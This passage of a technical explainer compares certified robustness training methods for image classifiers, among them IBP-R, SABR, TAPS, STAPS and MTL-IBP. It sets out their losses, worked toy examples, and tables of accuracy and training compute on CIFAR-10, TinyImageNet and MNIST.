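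Fan and Li describe AdvIBP's time per epoch as comparable to that of ordinary training, but they report no measured speed-up over COLT. They trained the largest network on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs and each of the others on one.

### IBP-R: a wider attack and narrower bounds

IBP Regularization (IBP-R), from De Palma and colleagues, keeps COLT's aim of training for a strong verifier. It trains all layers at once and attacks only the input, but the attack searches a larger box than the one to be certified. For a target radius of 2/255, the training radius is 2.1 times the target. A network that resists these stronger attacks is more likely to have a wide margin within the smaller box, so certification can succeed even with a loose bound.

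The second part of the loss is a penalty on unstable ReLUs in every layer, with limits from IBP:

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{\text{unstable}}(-l)\,u$$

The triangle that encloses an unstable ReLU's graph between l and u has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is half of (−l)u. Verifiers based on branch and bound commonly use this triangle, so its area measures how loose their relaxation is at that neuron. In the two-ReLU network, each triangle has area 1/2. The triangle shrinks when the interval narrows or moves towards one side of zero. Once the interval no longer straddles zero, the ReLU is stable and the penalty is zero.

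IBP-R relies on a complete verifier to prove robustness, so it doesn't train on the cross-entropy of IBP's worst-case scores. An earlier method by Xiao and colleagues (2019) also combined PGD with a penalty on unstable ReLUs, but reached only 45.93% certified accuracy at 2/255. IBP-R also uses a larger attack region and a newer verifier, so its gain over that method isn't due to the form of the penalty alone.

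A variant called masking turns off the penalty for any image on which the training attack succeeds, because the verifier is unlikely to certify that image even with tighter bounds.

To compare training times fairly, De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in Jax, the software framework they used for IBP-R. They ran both methods on the same small networks and the same Titan V. The accuracies below are means of three runs:

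| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 61.88% | 8.5 h |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 2.6 h |
| 2/255 | IBP-R with masking | 78.22% | 61.69% | 2.7 h |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 28.73% | 2.9 h |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 27.87% | 1.6 h |
| 8/255 | IBP-R with masking | 52.74% | 27.55% | 1.6 h |

IBP-R matches COLT's accuracy at 2/255 in less than a third of the time. At 8/255, it takes a little over half the time, but its certified accuracy is about one point lower. Masking raises clean accuracy at the larger radius but slightly lowers certified accuracy, and it doesn't help at the smaller radius. The comparison slightly favours IBP-R because De Palma and colleagues tuned its settings on the test images, a common practice in this field, but ran COLT with its published settings.

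Rewriting the code saved more time than changing the method. The Jax version of COLT ran 5.7 times as fast as the original at 2/255, whereas IBP-R was 3.3 times as fast as the Jax version. Comparing IBP-R with the original code would have shown a speed-up of nearly 19 times, most of it from software. (The rewrite did change one part of the algorithm, replacing the median in the width estimates with a geometric mean because medians run slowly in Jax.)

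COLT's certified accuracy is higher here than in the original paper, and De Palma and colleagues attribute this to their verifier, which uses branch and bound with a limit of 30 minutes per image. On the first 500 test images, the verifier averaged 113 seconds per correctly classified image for an IBP-R network at 2/255, running on a Titan Xp. Almost all of that average comes from the 5.7% of images that timed out. At this rate, the full test set would take about ten days on one GPU, nearly a hundred times as long as training. The actual time may be lower, because the verifier stops early on images that seem likely to time out.

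IBP-R's 2.6 hours matches the time Shi and colleagues needed for CNN7, but only because IBP-R makes many more passes over the training set with a much smaller network. It uses the same eight-step attack as COLT, so each training step takes about 11 passes: eight for the attack, one to train on the result and two for the bound. A clean loss adds another pass per step for the first 600 of 800 epochs. The whole run comes to about 9,400 passes over the training set, compared with 480 for Shi and colleagues.

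## How does SABR use small boxes, and what does that add to a step?

COLT and IBP-R did well on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 but fell behind interval-only training at 8/255. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), a hybrid that at least matched the best earlier methods for ReLU networks at both radii. SABR uses an attack to pick a small part of the allowed region, then runs IBP on that part only.

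### From attack to box

A SABR training step has four parts:

1. Run PGD for k steps from a random point in the allowed box. Call the result x_adv.
2. Pull x_adv back towards the clean image x until every pixel is within (1 − λ)ε of its clean value. Call the result x′.
3. Put a box of radius λε around x′. Because of the pull-back, it fits inside the allowed box.
4. Propagate the small box with IBP, compute the cross-entropy of the most pessimistic scores, and update the weights to reduce it.

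In symbols,

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_{adv},\;x-(1-\lambda)\epsilon,\;x+(1-\lambda)\epsilon\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{SABR}=\mathcal{L}_{ver}\ \text{computed over}\ \{z:\|z-x'\|_\infty\le\lambda\epsilon\}$$

SABR's over-approximation coefficient, λ, sets the size of the small box. At λ = 0, the box is a single point and the loss is the attack loss. At λ = 1, the box is the whole allowed box and the loss is the ordinary IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues prove that the loss rises continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as λ grows. For a given x_adv, each box contains all the boxes with a smaller λ, so its IBP limits are at least as wide.

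In the two-ReLU network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the clean input is 0 and ε is 1. The true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. If λ = 0.2 and the attack finds x = 1, the pull-back moves this point to 0.8, which makes the small box [0.6, 1.0]. In this box −x is always negative, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first has the interval [0.6, 1.0]. The upper bound on the sum is then 1, which matches the true maximum.

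The result is exact because the small box doesn't contain zero, so both ReLUs are stable. For other values of λ, the box is [1 − 2λ, 1]. The upper limit on the function's output stays at 1 until λ reaches 1/2 and then rises as 2λ. IBP training therefore has to flatten the function to half its safe height to push this limit below 1, while training with a small λ does not.

### Why the loss is no longer a guaranteed bound

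SABR got the right answer here because the attack found the true maximum. If the output were ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x) instead, the true maximum would be 2, at x = −1, but a PGD attack that starts at any positive x would climb to x = 1 and stop. With λ = 0.2, the small box would again be [0.6, 1.0], and its upper limit would be 1, half the true maximum. Half of all random starts would give this result.

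This can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier checks the whole allowed box without using λ, the attack or the training loss. If training missed a harmful input near some test image, the verifier can't prove that image robust, which lowers certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues certified their networks with MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on branch and bound.

"Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need" also measures the error in SABR's estimate of the worst-case margin, using small three-layer networks trained on MNIST. A solver computed the exact margin for the first 100 test images. SABR's estimates often overstated the networks' robustness, but on average they were closer to the exact value than either IBP's or PGD's. The PGD attack in this comparison used 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class, which made it much stronger than the eight-step attack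 inside SABR.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues lowered the estimate further with ReLU shrinking. At an unstable ReLU with upper limit u, this replaces IBP's output interval [0, u] with [0, 0.8u], which takes almost no extra compute. In the two-ReLU network with λ = 1, it reduces the upper limit from 2 to 1.6. With λ = 0.2, it changes nothing because no ReLU is unstable.

With shrinking, the limits no longer cover even the small box, since the ReLU can really output u. The training loss can then be lower than the loss at the attack point itself. (Müller and colleagues' formula leaves ReLUs that are always on unchanged. De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues describe the factor as applying to the bounds before every ReLU.)

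### How box size affects the bound

IBP gives each wrong class i an interval for its score minus the correct class's score. If this interval has centre c_i and radius r_i, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{\,c_i+r_i}\Big)$$

Training can reduce the loss by lowering the centres, which roughly means classifying x′ more confidently, or by reducing the radii, which means making the function flatter. IBP on the full region produces large radii, so much of the training goes into flattening the function. A smaller λ makes the radii smaller from the start.

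The radii shrink by more than the box does. Linear layers keep the proportion, so a box a quarter as wide comes out a quarter as wide. ReLU layers add a further reduction when more neurons have negative inputs than positive ones. Suppose three neurons have intervals centred at −1 and one has an interval centred at +1:

- With radius 2, each negative neuron has the interval [−3, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1], with radius 0.5. The positive neuron has [−1, 3], which becomes [0, 3], with radius 1.5. The average output radius is 0.75.
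- With radius 0.5, the negative neurons stay off and their output radius is 0. The positive neuron keeps its radius of 0.5. The average is 0.125.

The input intervals are four times narrower, and the output intervals are six times narrower on average. With equal numbers of negative and positive neurons, the output intervals would also be four times narrower. Müller and colleagues prove more generally that if negative centres are more common than positive centres of the same size, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius.

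The effect compounds over the layers. Müller and colleagues found that the IBP loss grew roughly exponentially with box size in networks trained with IBP or SABR. In a PGD-trained network, the loss grew only slightly faster than linearly, which they attribute to the large share of unstable ReLUs. On average, a ReLU halves a very wide interval, wherever the interval is centred.

They counted ReLU states on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over layers and test images:

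| Training method | ReLUs on at a single input | ReLUs unstable over the allowed box |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses nearly as many of its neurons as the PGD network but has far fewer unstable ReLUs for a verifier to split on.

Training on small boxes also conflicts less with clean accuracy. Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of each training loss and that of the ordinary clean loss. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

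*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines how much IBP training restricts a network. It defines tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius of IBP's box. The two-ReLU network on [−1, 1] has a tightness of 1/2. Requiring a tightness of 1 for every input box severely restricts a network. In a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If the combined weight matrix is d × d and no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely.

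In experiments, IBP training brought tightness close to 1. SABR raised it less, and the increase depended mainly on the size of the propagated box rather than on ε. Networks trained with SABR performed better. A stronger verifier can therefore certify a network even when IBP is not nearly exact on it.

### Choosing λ

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and certified the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers: IBP, the linear-bound verifier DeepPoly, and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, the three certified almost the same number of images. As λ decreased, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy fell quickly with IBP and more slowly with DeepPoly. MN-BaB's certified accuracy first rose, because the networks were more accurate, and then fell once training no longer kept the intervals narrow enough. Narrower networks showed this pattern more strongly.

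The values they chose for their main results differ a lot between settings:

| Dataset | ε | λ | Radius of the small box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the small box is a tenth as wide as the allowed box in each of 3,072 dimensions. Covering the allowed box would take 10³⁰⁷² such boxes, so the result depends on choosing a good one.

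Müller and colleagues explain SABR's success by arguing that the loss on one well-chosen box is a good estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by training with several values of λ and measuring the loss on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images. As a stand-in for the true worst-case loss, they used an upper bound from 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class. They then picked two values of λ for each radius. One made the SABR loss closest to this bound on average, and the other gave the lowest sum of the bound and the clean loss. Retrained on the full training set, the networks had these test accuracies:

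| ε | λ | Reason for choosing λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.003 | closest estimate | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| 2/255 | 0.01 | lowest sum | 79.69% | 63.33% |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | closest estimate | 51.95% | 35.01% |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | lowest sum | 57.23% | 33.47% |

If clean and certified accuracy count equally, the closest estimate of the worst-case loss did not give the best balance at either radius. At 8/255, an underestimate gave the better balance. Someone who cares only about certified accuracy would still choose λ = 0.7 there, which raises certified accuracy by 1.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by more than five.

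The 2/255 runs raise a second problem for Müller and colleagues' explanation. De Palma and colleagues took both the attack region and λε from a training radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the region to be certified. A box there couldn't contain the worst allowed input, yet the network with λ = 0.01 had higher clean and certified accuracy than Müller and colleagues' own. De Palma and colleagues conclude that being able to tune the loss between the attack loss and the IBP loss is what matters. This fits their results, but it doesn't explain why the two losses should be mixed by putting a box around the attack point rather than in some other way, and they argue that other mixtures work about as well.

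The original λ for TinyImageNet was probably far too high. De Palma and colleagues lowered it from 0.4 to 0.01 and got 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy, up from 28.85% and 20.46%. They also multiplied the L1 penalty on the weights by 50 and used a one-step attack, so λ may not account for the whole gain. Mao and colleagues found in their benchmark that published results in this field generally came from undertuned settings. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the size of the box together with the attack's radius, step size and number of steps, and report that the balance between clean and certified accuracy depends on complex interactions between settings.

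### What the attack contributes

The attack accounts for most of the compute in a SABR step, so it matters whether a cheaper way of placing the box would do. Müller and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with λ = 0.05 and the first 1,000 test images:

| Position of the small box | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-step PGD, pulled back (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
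| Eight-step PGD, not pulled back | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| One-step FGSM | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Centred on the clean image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Without an attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. A one-step attack recovers most of the loss, and the other seven steps add 2.8 points, or 28 images. Leaving out the pull-back lets the box extend outside the allowed region and increases the number of certified images by nine, too few to show a real advantage on a sample of this size.

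Even on the small box, which is a twentieth as wide as the allowed one, replacing IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP lowered certified accuracy to 56.7% and barely changed clean accuracy.

### Counting the passes

A SABR step with k attack steps takes about k + 3 passes. The attack takes k, and IBP takes two on the small box, as it does on the full one. The last pass runs the clean images for batch normalization, as in Shi and colleagues' recipe.

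Müller and colleagues use k = 8 attack steps, which gives 11 passes per training step. The first four attack steps each move every pixel by ε/2, which together is enough to cross the whole allowed box, and the last four are ten to a hundred times smaller. An IBP training step takes three passes, so SABR takes about 3.7 times as much compute per step. Adversarial training with the same eight-step attack takes nine passes, so including the bound adds only two.

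The value of λ doesn't affect the count, since propagating a small box takes as much arithmetic as propagating a large one. Tuning λ does require more compute, because each value tried needs a full training run.

The CIFAR-10 schedule at 2/255 has one epoch of ordinary training and 159 epochs of SABR, which together make about 1,750 passes over the training set. Shi and colleagues' IBP recipe makes about 480. On the same model of GPU, SABR takes 7.1 hours and IBP takes 2.6, a smaller ratio than that between their pass counts.

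With a one-step attack, a SABR step takes four passes, one more than an IBP step. De Palma and colleagues' retuned TinyImageNet network used a one-step attack, which cut the compute per step to roughly a third of the original SABR network's. The retuned network was also more accurate on both measures.

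## How do TAPS and STAPS divide the network, and what does that add to a step?

SABR shrinks the box that enters the network, but it still uses intervals in every layer, and their error compounds with depth. Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks (*TAPS*; Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) propagates intervals through only the early layers (the interval part) and runs an attack through the later ones (the attack part).

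### An attack inside a hidden box

A TAPS training step works as follows:

1. Propagate the whole allowed box through the interval part with IBP. This gives every hidden neuron at the split a lower limit l and an upper limit u.
2. Run PGD inside this hidden box, looking for hidden values that give a high loss at the output. The attack only has to clip each value to [l, u] after every step.
3. Compute the loss from the hidden values found, and update the weights of both parts.

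Unlike COLT, TAPS trains all layers together, and its hidden region is a plain box instead of a zonotope.

TAPS gains nothing from a split after the last ReLU layer. The attack part is then linear, and for a linear layer IBP already gives the exact maximum of each output over the box that enters it. In the two-ReLU network, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), h₁ and h₂ each range over [0, 1] in the hidden box, and an attack on h₁ + h₂ over that box returns 2, as IBP does.

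Suppose the attack part instead computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-h_1)$$

This is |h₁ − h₂|. For real inputs h₁ − h₂ = x, so the true maximum is still 1. IBP gives both differences the interval [−1, 1] and again returns 2. The attack evaluates the output at single points, and the largest value it can find is 1, at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Stopping the intervals early removes the error they would have added in the later layers.

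The hidden box still contains points, such as (1, 1), that no input produces. Adding the term 3·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) to the output makes these points matter. Real inputs have h₁ + h₂ = |x|, which never exceeds 1, so the new term is zero for them and the true maximum stays at 1. But the output at (1, 1) is now 1.5, and IBP's limit rises to 3.5. A PGD attack with small steps reaches (1, 1) only if it starts where h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5, which is one eighth of the box. From almost anywhere else, it climbs to (1, 0) or (0, 1) and returns 1. The attack then misses the highest point in the box, but no input produces that point, so the attack's underestimate cancels IBP's overestimate.

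The two errors may differ in size. A hidden attack, like SABR's input attack, can also stop at a local maximum below the true maximum. The TAPS loss can therefore be above or below the worst-case loss, though it never exceeds the IBP loss.

Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with IBP, SABR and TAPS, and used a solver to compute the exact worst-case loss for every test image, to see how well the errors cancel. SABR's mean error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's, with much less spread. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error, so its low mean error doesn't just come from large errors of opposite sign. Exact solvers are practical only on small networks, so the fivefold reduction may not carry over to CNN7.

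A more precise estimate didn't reliably produce a better network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS scored about one point lower than SABR in certified accuracy and more than four points lower in clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues found a similar result when they varied SABR's box size.

### The gradient connector

To train the interval part, gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when the limits l and u move. The loss depends on the hidden values ẑ that the attack found, and those depend on l and u through a random start and many clipped steps. TAPS replaces this complicated dependence with a simple rule, the gradient connector. For hidden neuron i,

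$$\frac{\partial\hat z_i}{\partial l_i}=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\hat z_i-l_i}{c\,(u_i-l_i)}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial\hat z_i}{\partial u_i}=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{u_i-\hat z_i}{c\,(u_i-l_i)}\right)$$

The constant c, between 0 and 1, controls how close the attack's value must be to a limit before that limit receives any gradient. Each neuron's limits affect only that neuron's value, because a box doesn't describe how neurons depend on each other.

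For example, if a neuron has the interval [0, 1] and the attack stops at 0.9, the connector with the default c = 0.5 gives the upper limit a weight of 0.8 and the lower limit a weight of 0. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of ẑ, the upper limit receives a gradient of 1.6, so training lowers that limit. The gradient then passes back through the interval part by ordinary backpropagation. If the two limits of a neuron coincide, each gets half the gradient, and the neuron trains as it would in an ordinary network.

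At c = 0, a limit receives a gradient only if the attack's value lies exactly on it. Mao and colleagues regard this binary version as mathematically correct, since moving a limit matters only if the attack's value lies on it. But attacks often stop between the limits, which leaves many neurons with no gradient, and an arbitrarily small shift of a limit can switch its weight between 0 and 1. At c = 1, the weights in the example are 0.9 and 0.1, so the lower limit receives a gradient even though the attack stopped near the upper one. The default of 0.5 is the largest value at which the two limits never both receive a gradient (except when they coincide).

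In the ablation, the binary version had poor accuracy on clean images and on the hidden points found by the attack. Accuracy on the hidden points peaked at c = 0.5.

### One attack or one per class

Let d_i(z) be the score of wrong class i minus the score of the correct class at hidden point z. Ordinary PGD looks for one point that maximizes the cross-entropy, which gives the single-estimator loss:

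$$\mathcal{L}_{single}=\max_{z\in[l,u]}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{d_i(z)}\Big)$$

This can overlook a misclassification. Suppose there are two wrong classes and the hidden box contains three points:

| Hidden point | d₁ | d₂ | Cross-entropy | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −3 | 0.77 | no |
| B | −3 | 0.1 | 0.77 | no |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.97 | yes |

Even a perfect attack on the cross-entropy returns C, where the network is right, and misses both points where it is wrong. TAPS therefore attacks each wrong class separately and combines the results in a multi-estimator loss:

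$$\mathcal{L}_{TAPS}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{\max_{z\in[l,u]}d_i(z)}\Big)$$

Here both maxima are 0.1, and the loss is 1.17. No single point reaches both, so the combined loss is deliberately pessimistic. A positive maximum for any class now means the attack found a misclassified point.

Using separate attacks means running one per wrong class for each image, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and 199 on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues compared this with using a single attack per image on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. With three ReLU layers in the attack part, separate attacks raised certified accuracy only from 92.91% to 93.03%, and with six, from 92.41% to 92.70%. With one ReLU layer, training with a single attack repeatedly collapsed and ended at 31.47% clean accuracy, while separate attacks reached 97.94% clean and 93.62% certified accuracy.

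### Keeping the network provable

A network can have a low TAPS loss and still be too hard for a verifier. TAPS therefore multiplies its loss by the IBP loss of the whole network, $\mathcal{L}_{ver}$. The product rule gives two terms, and a weight w controls their balance. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{ver}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{TAPS}+\mathcal{L}_{TAPS}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ver}$$

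Multiplying the IBP and TAPS losses is meant to make each image provable with at least one of the two bounds, since a product is small when either factor is. In practice, Mao and colleagues average each loss over the batch before multiplying, to reduce the variance of the gradient. The factor that scales an image's gradient is then a batch average, which doesn't show whether that image is already provable.

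They varied w on MNIST at a radius of 0.3:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| w = 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% |
| w = 5 | 98.16% | 94.18% | 93.55% |
| w = 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
| w = 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| TAPS only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% |

(The last two rows cover only the test images that the verifier finished in two days.) Training on the TAPS loss alone gave slightly higher accuracy under attack than w = 5, but the verifier could certify fewer than a fifth of the images. The more precise loss is therefore not usable without the looser one. Mao and colleagues chose w = 5 as the default, although w = 10 gave slightly higher certified accuracy on TinyImageNet (20.89% against 20.82%).

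### Where to split

Moving the split towards the input leaves fewer layers to IBP, so training flattens the network less. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with the split in every possible position, with zero ReLU layers in the attack part being ordinary IBP:

| ReLU layers in the attack part | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 48.15% | 34.60% |
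| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 47.28% | 33.12% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 48.76% | 33.12% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 50.19% | 34.35% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 50.20% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 51.03% | 34.44% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rises as the attack part gets longer over almost the whole range, and the best split adds 5.4 points. At 8/255, only one split position gives higher certified accuracy than IBP, by half a point. That lead may well be noise, because three repeats of TAPS at this radius averaged 34.57% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.46.

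Optimization is part of the problem at 8/255. The TAPS estimate can be computed on a trained network with any split, and a network should do best on the split it was trained with. But the network trained with one ReLU layer in the attack part did best on every split, which suggests that gradient descent failed to minimize the losses with longer attack parts.

Trying many splits would be impractical if each network needed complete verification. Mao and colleagues instead select networks by TAPS accuracy, the share of images for which every hidden attack fails. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, TAPS accuracy had a correlation of 0.997 with certified accuracy and averaged 0.28 points higher. The difference had a standard deviation of about one point, so TAPS accuracy can rule out bad settings but can't reliably rank two with similar results.

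### STAPS: starting from a small box

STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It first attacks the input to choose a small box, as in SABR. It then uses IBP to propagate the box through the interval part of the network and runs the hidden attacks inside the resulting box.

SABR's small box fixes the case in which TAPS was no better than IBP. In the two-ReLU network, only one ReLU is on over the box [0.6, 1.0], so the hidden attack returns the true maximum of 1.

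STAPS can leave more layers to IBP than TAPS can, because its small box already prevents much of the over-approximation. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used a box a tenth as wide as the allowed one and put only one ReLU layer in the attack part, whereas TAPS needed five. STAPS still beat TAPS by 4.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of certified accuracy. It beat SABR by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, so most of the improvement over TAPS appears to come from the small box.

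### Counting the passes

A TAPS step includes everything in an IBP step, because its loss contains the IBP loss of the whole network. That takes three passes, counting the clean images for batch normalization. The hidden attacks come on top, but they run only through the attack part. If this part accounts for a share s of the network's arithmetic, an attack with k steps takes (k + 1)s passes, including the final computation that updates the weights. With K classes, a step takes

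$$3+(K-1)(k+1)\,s$$

passes. STAPS adds another k passes for the attack on the input. (The cost formula that Mao and colleagues give in CTBENCH has the same structure. It counts K attacks and leaves out the clean images and the IBP loss in the attack part.)

With one ReLU layer, the attack part consists of the last two linear layers and the ReLU between them. From the layer sizes of CNN7, this is about 11% of the multiplications on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet it is about 4%, because the larger images add work mainly in the convolutions. The table gives passes per step without restarts:

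| Dataset | ReLU layers in the attack part | Share s | Attacks per image | TAPS, k = 1 | TAPS, k = 8 | STAPS, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 11% | 9 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99% | 9 | 21 | 83 | 91 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 4% | 199 | 18 | 72 | 80 |
| TinyImageNet | 2 | 12% | 199 | 53 | 226 | 234 |

A SABR training step with eight attack steps takes 11 passes on either dataset. Mao and colleagues say TAPS takes about as much compute as other recent methods. That is true on CIFAR-10 with a short attack part, but with the five ReLU layers that TAPS needs at 2/255, a training step takes over seven times as many passes as a SABR step.

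Compute differs less over a whole run than in a single step, because TAPS trains with the IBP loss alone while the perturbation radius is rising. On CIFAR-10, this phase lasts 80 of the 160 epochs. With eight-step attacks, a TAPS run takes about 1,200 passes over the training set with one ReLU layer in the attack part and about 6,900 with five, compared with 1,750 for SABR. The predicted ratio between the two TAPS runs is 5.7, close to the 5.2 that Mao and colleagues measured in wall-clock time.

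On TinyImageNet, the number of passes per step depends mostly on the number of classes, as it did for CROWN-IBP before loss fusion. A single attack per image would cut a step from 72 passes to between three and four, but it would also combine one attack with a short attack part, and training with that combination collapsed on MNIST. Moving the split one ReLU layer earlier roughly triples the arithmetic in the attack part, and training time rose by about the same factor, from 3.5 to 10.9 days. Certified accuracy rose from 20.82% to 20.84%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

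Shortening the attack is a safer way to save compute. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, the conference poster for TAPS, reports that training is stable with respect to attack strength and that even one attack step can give good results. Restarts add compute. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues ran every attack from three starting points, which raises the count at 2/255 from 83 passes per training step to about 225. Kaulen and colleagues ruled out restarts in their comparison of certified training methods to keep training compute manageable.

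## How does MTL-IBP simplify the combination, and what does it add to a step?

SABR applies IBP to a smaller box, and TAPS applies it to fewer layers. De Palma and colleagues proposed a simpler method, MTL-IBP, which computes the attack loss and the ordinary IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average of the two. The name comes from multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several objectives at once. If this average did as well as SABR and TAPS, their more elaborate ways of combining attacks with IBP could not be the reason for their success.

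### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues define a property that they think explains why the better hybrids work. Take a family of losses with one coefficient α between 0 and 1. The family is expressive if:

- at α = 0 it equals the attack loss, and at α = 1 it equals the loss from the propagated bound;
- for every α in between, its value lies between those two losses;
- its value changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

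This definition is still in use, for example in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

SABR meets the definition if we treat its box-size setting λ as α, because its loss rises continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as the box grows. TAPS has no comparable coefficient because its split can only move by a whole layer.

The definition of an expressive loss fixes its two endpoints but says little about how the loss changes between them. For example, replacing α with α² in any expressive loss gives another expressive loss. De Palma and colleagues hypothesize that how the loss changes between the endpoints matters much less than being able to reach any value between them.

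### Three ways to mix

To test this, they built three losses that differ only in what they average. Let d_i be the score of wrong class i minus the score of the correct class at the attack point, and let D_i be IBP's upper limit on that difference over the whole box. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages these differences before computing the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{(1-\alpha)d_i+\alpha D_i}\Big)$$

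MTL-IBP averages the losses themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MTL}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{ver}$$

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which puts the coefficient in the exponents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Exp}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{ver}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the output of the two-ReLU network is the loss. The attack returns 1 and IBP returns 2, so MTL-IBP gives 1 + α and Exp-IBP gives 2 to the power α. At α = 0.5 these are 1.5 and about 1.41. CC-IBP also gives 1.5, since averaging outputs is the same as averaging losses here. The true maximum is 1, so all three overestimate it, while SABR with λ = 0.5 gives exactly 1.

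With cross-entropy the three losses can be far apart. Take a classifier with one wrong class and an image on which the attack fails clearly (d = −4) but IBP's bound is too loose to prove anything (D = 4):

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.418 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.018 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 4.018 | 4.018 | 4.018 |

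As α increases, a loose bound raises the MTL-IBP loss much sooner than the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below either of the others at the same α. In CC-IBP, a large safety margin at the attack point offsets a loose bound inside the exponent, whereas MTL-IBP adds the IBP loss as a separate term that this margin can't reduce.

Earlier work used formulas similar or identical to MTL-IBP's. Gowal and colleagues' loss uses the clean loss instead of the attack loss and changes its weight during training, whereas MTL-IBP keeps α constant. The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the formula. Fan and Li's equal-weight baseline for AdvIBP uses the same formula as MTL-IBP but certified only 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues' network, also with equal weights, certified 34.64% with IBP alone. De Palma and colleagues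 attribute the difference to the baseline's stage-by-stage training, similar to COLT's, and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialization and warm-up penalties.

### Why a small α is enough

De Palma and colleagues chose these coefficients for their main results. ImageNet64 is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with the images reduced to 64×64 pixels. It has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

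| Dataset | ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

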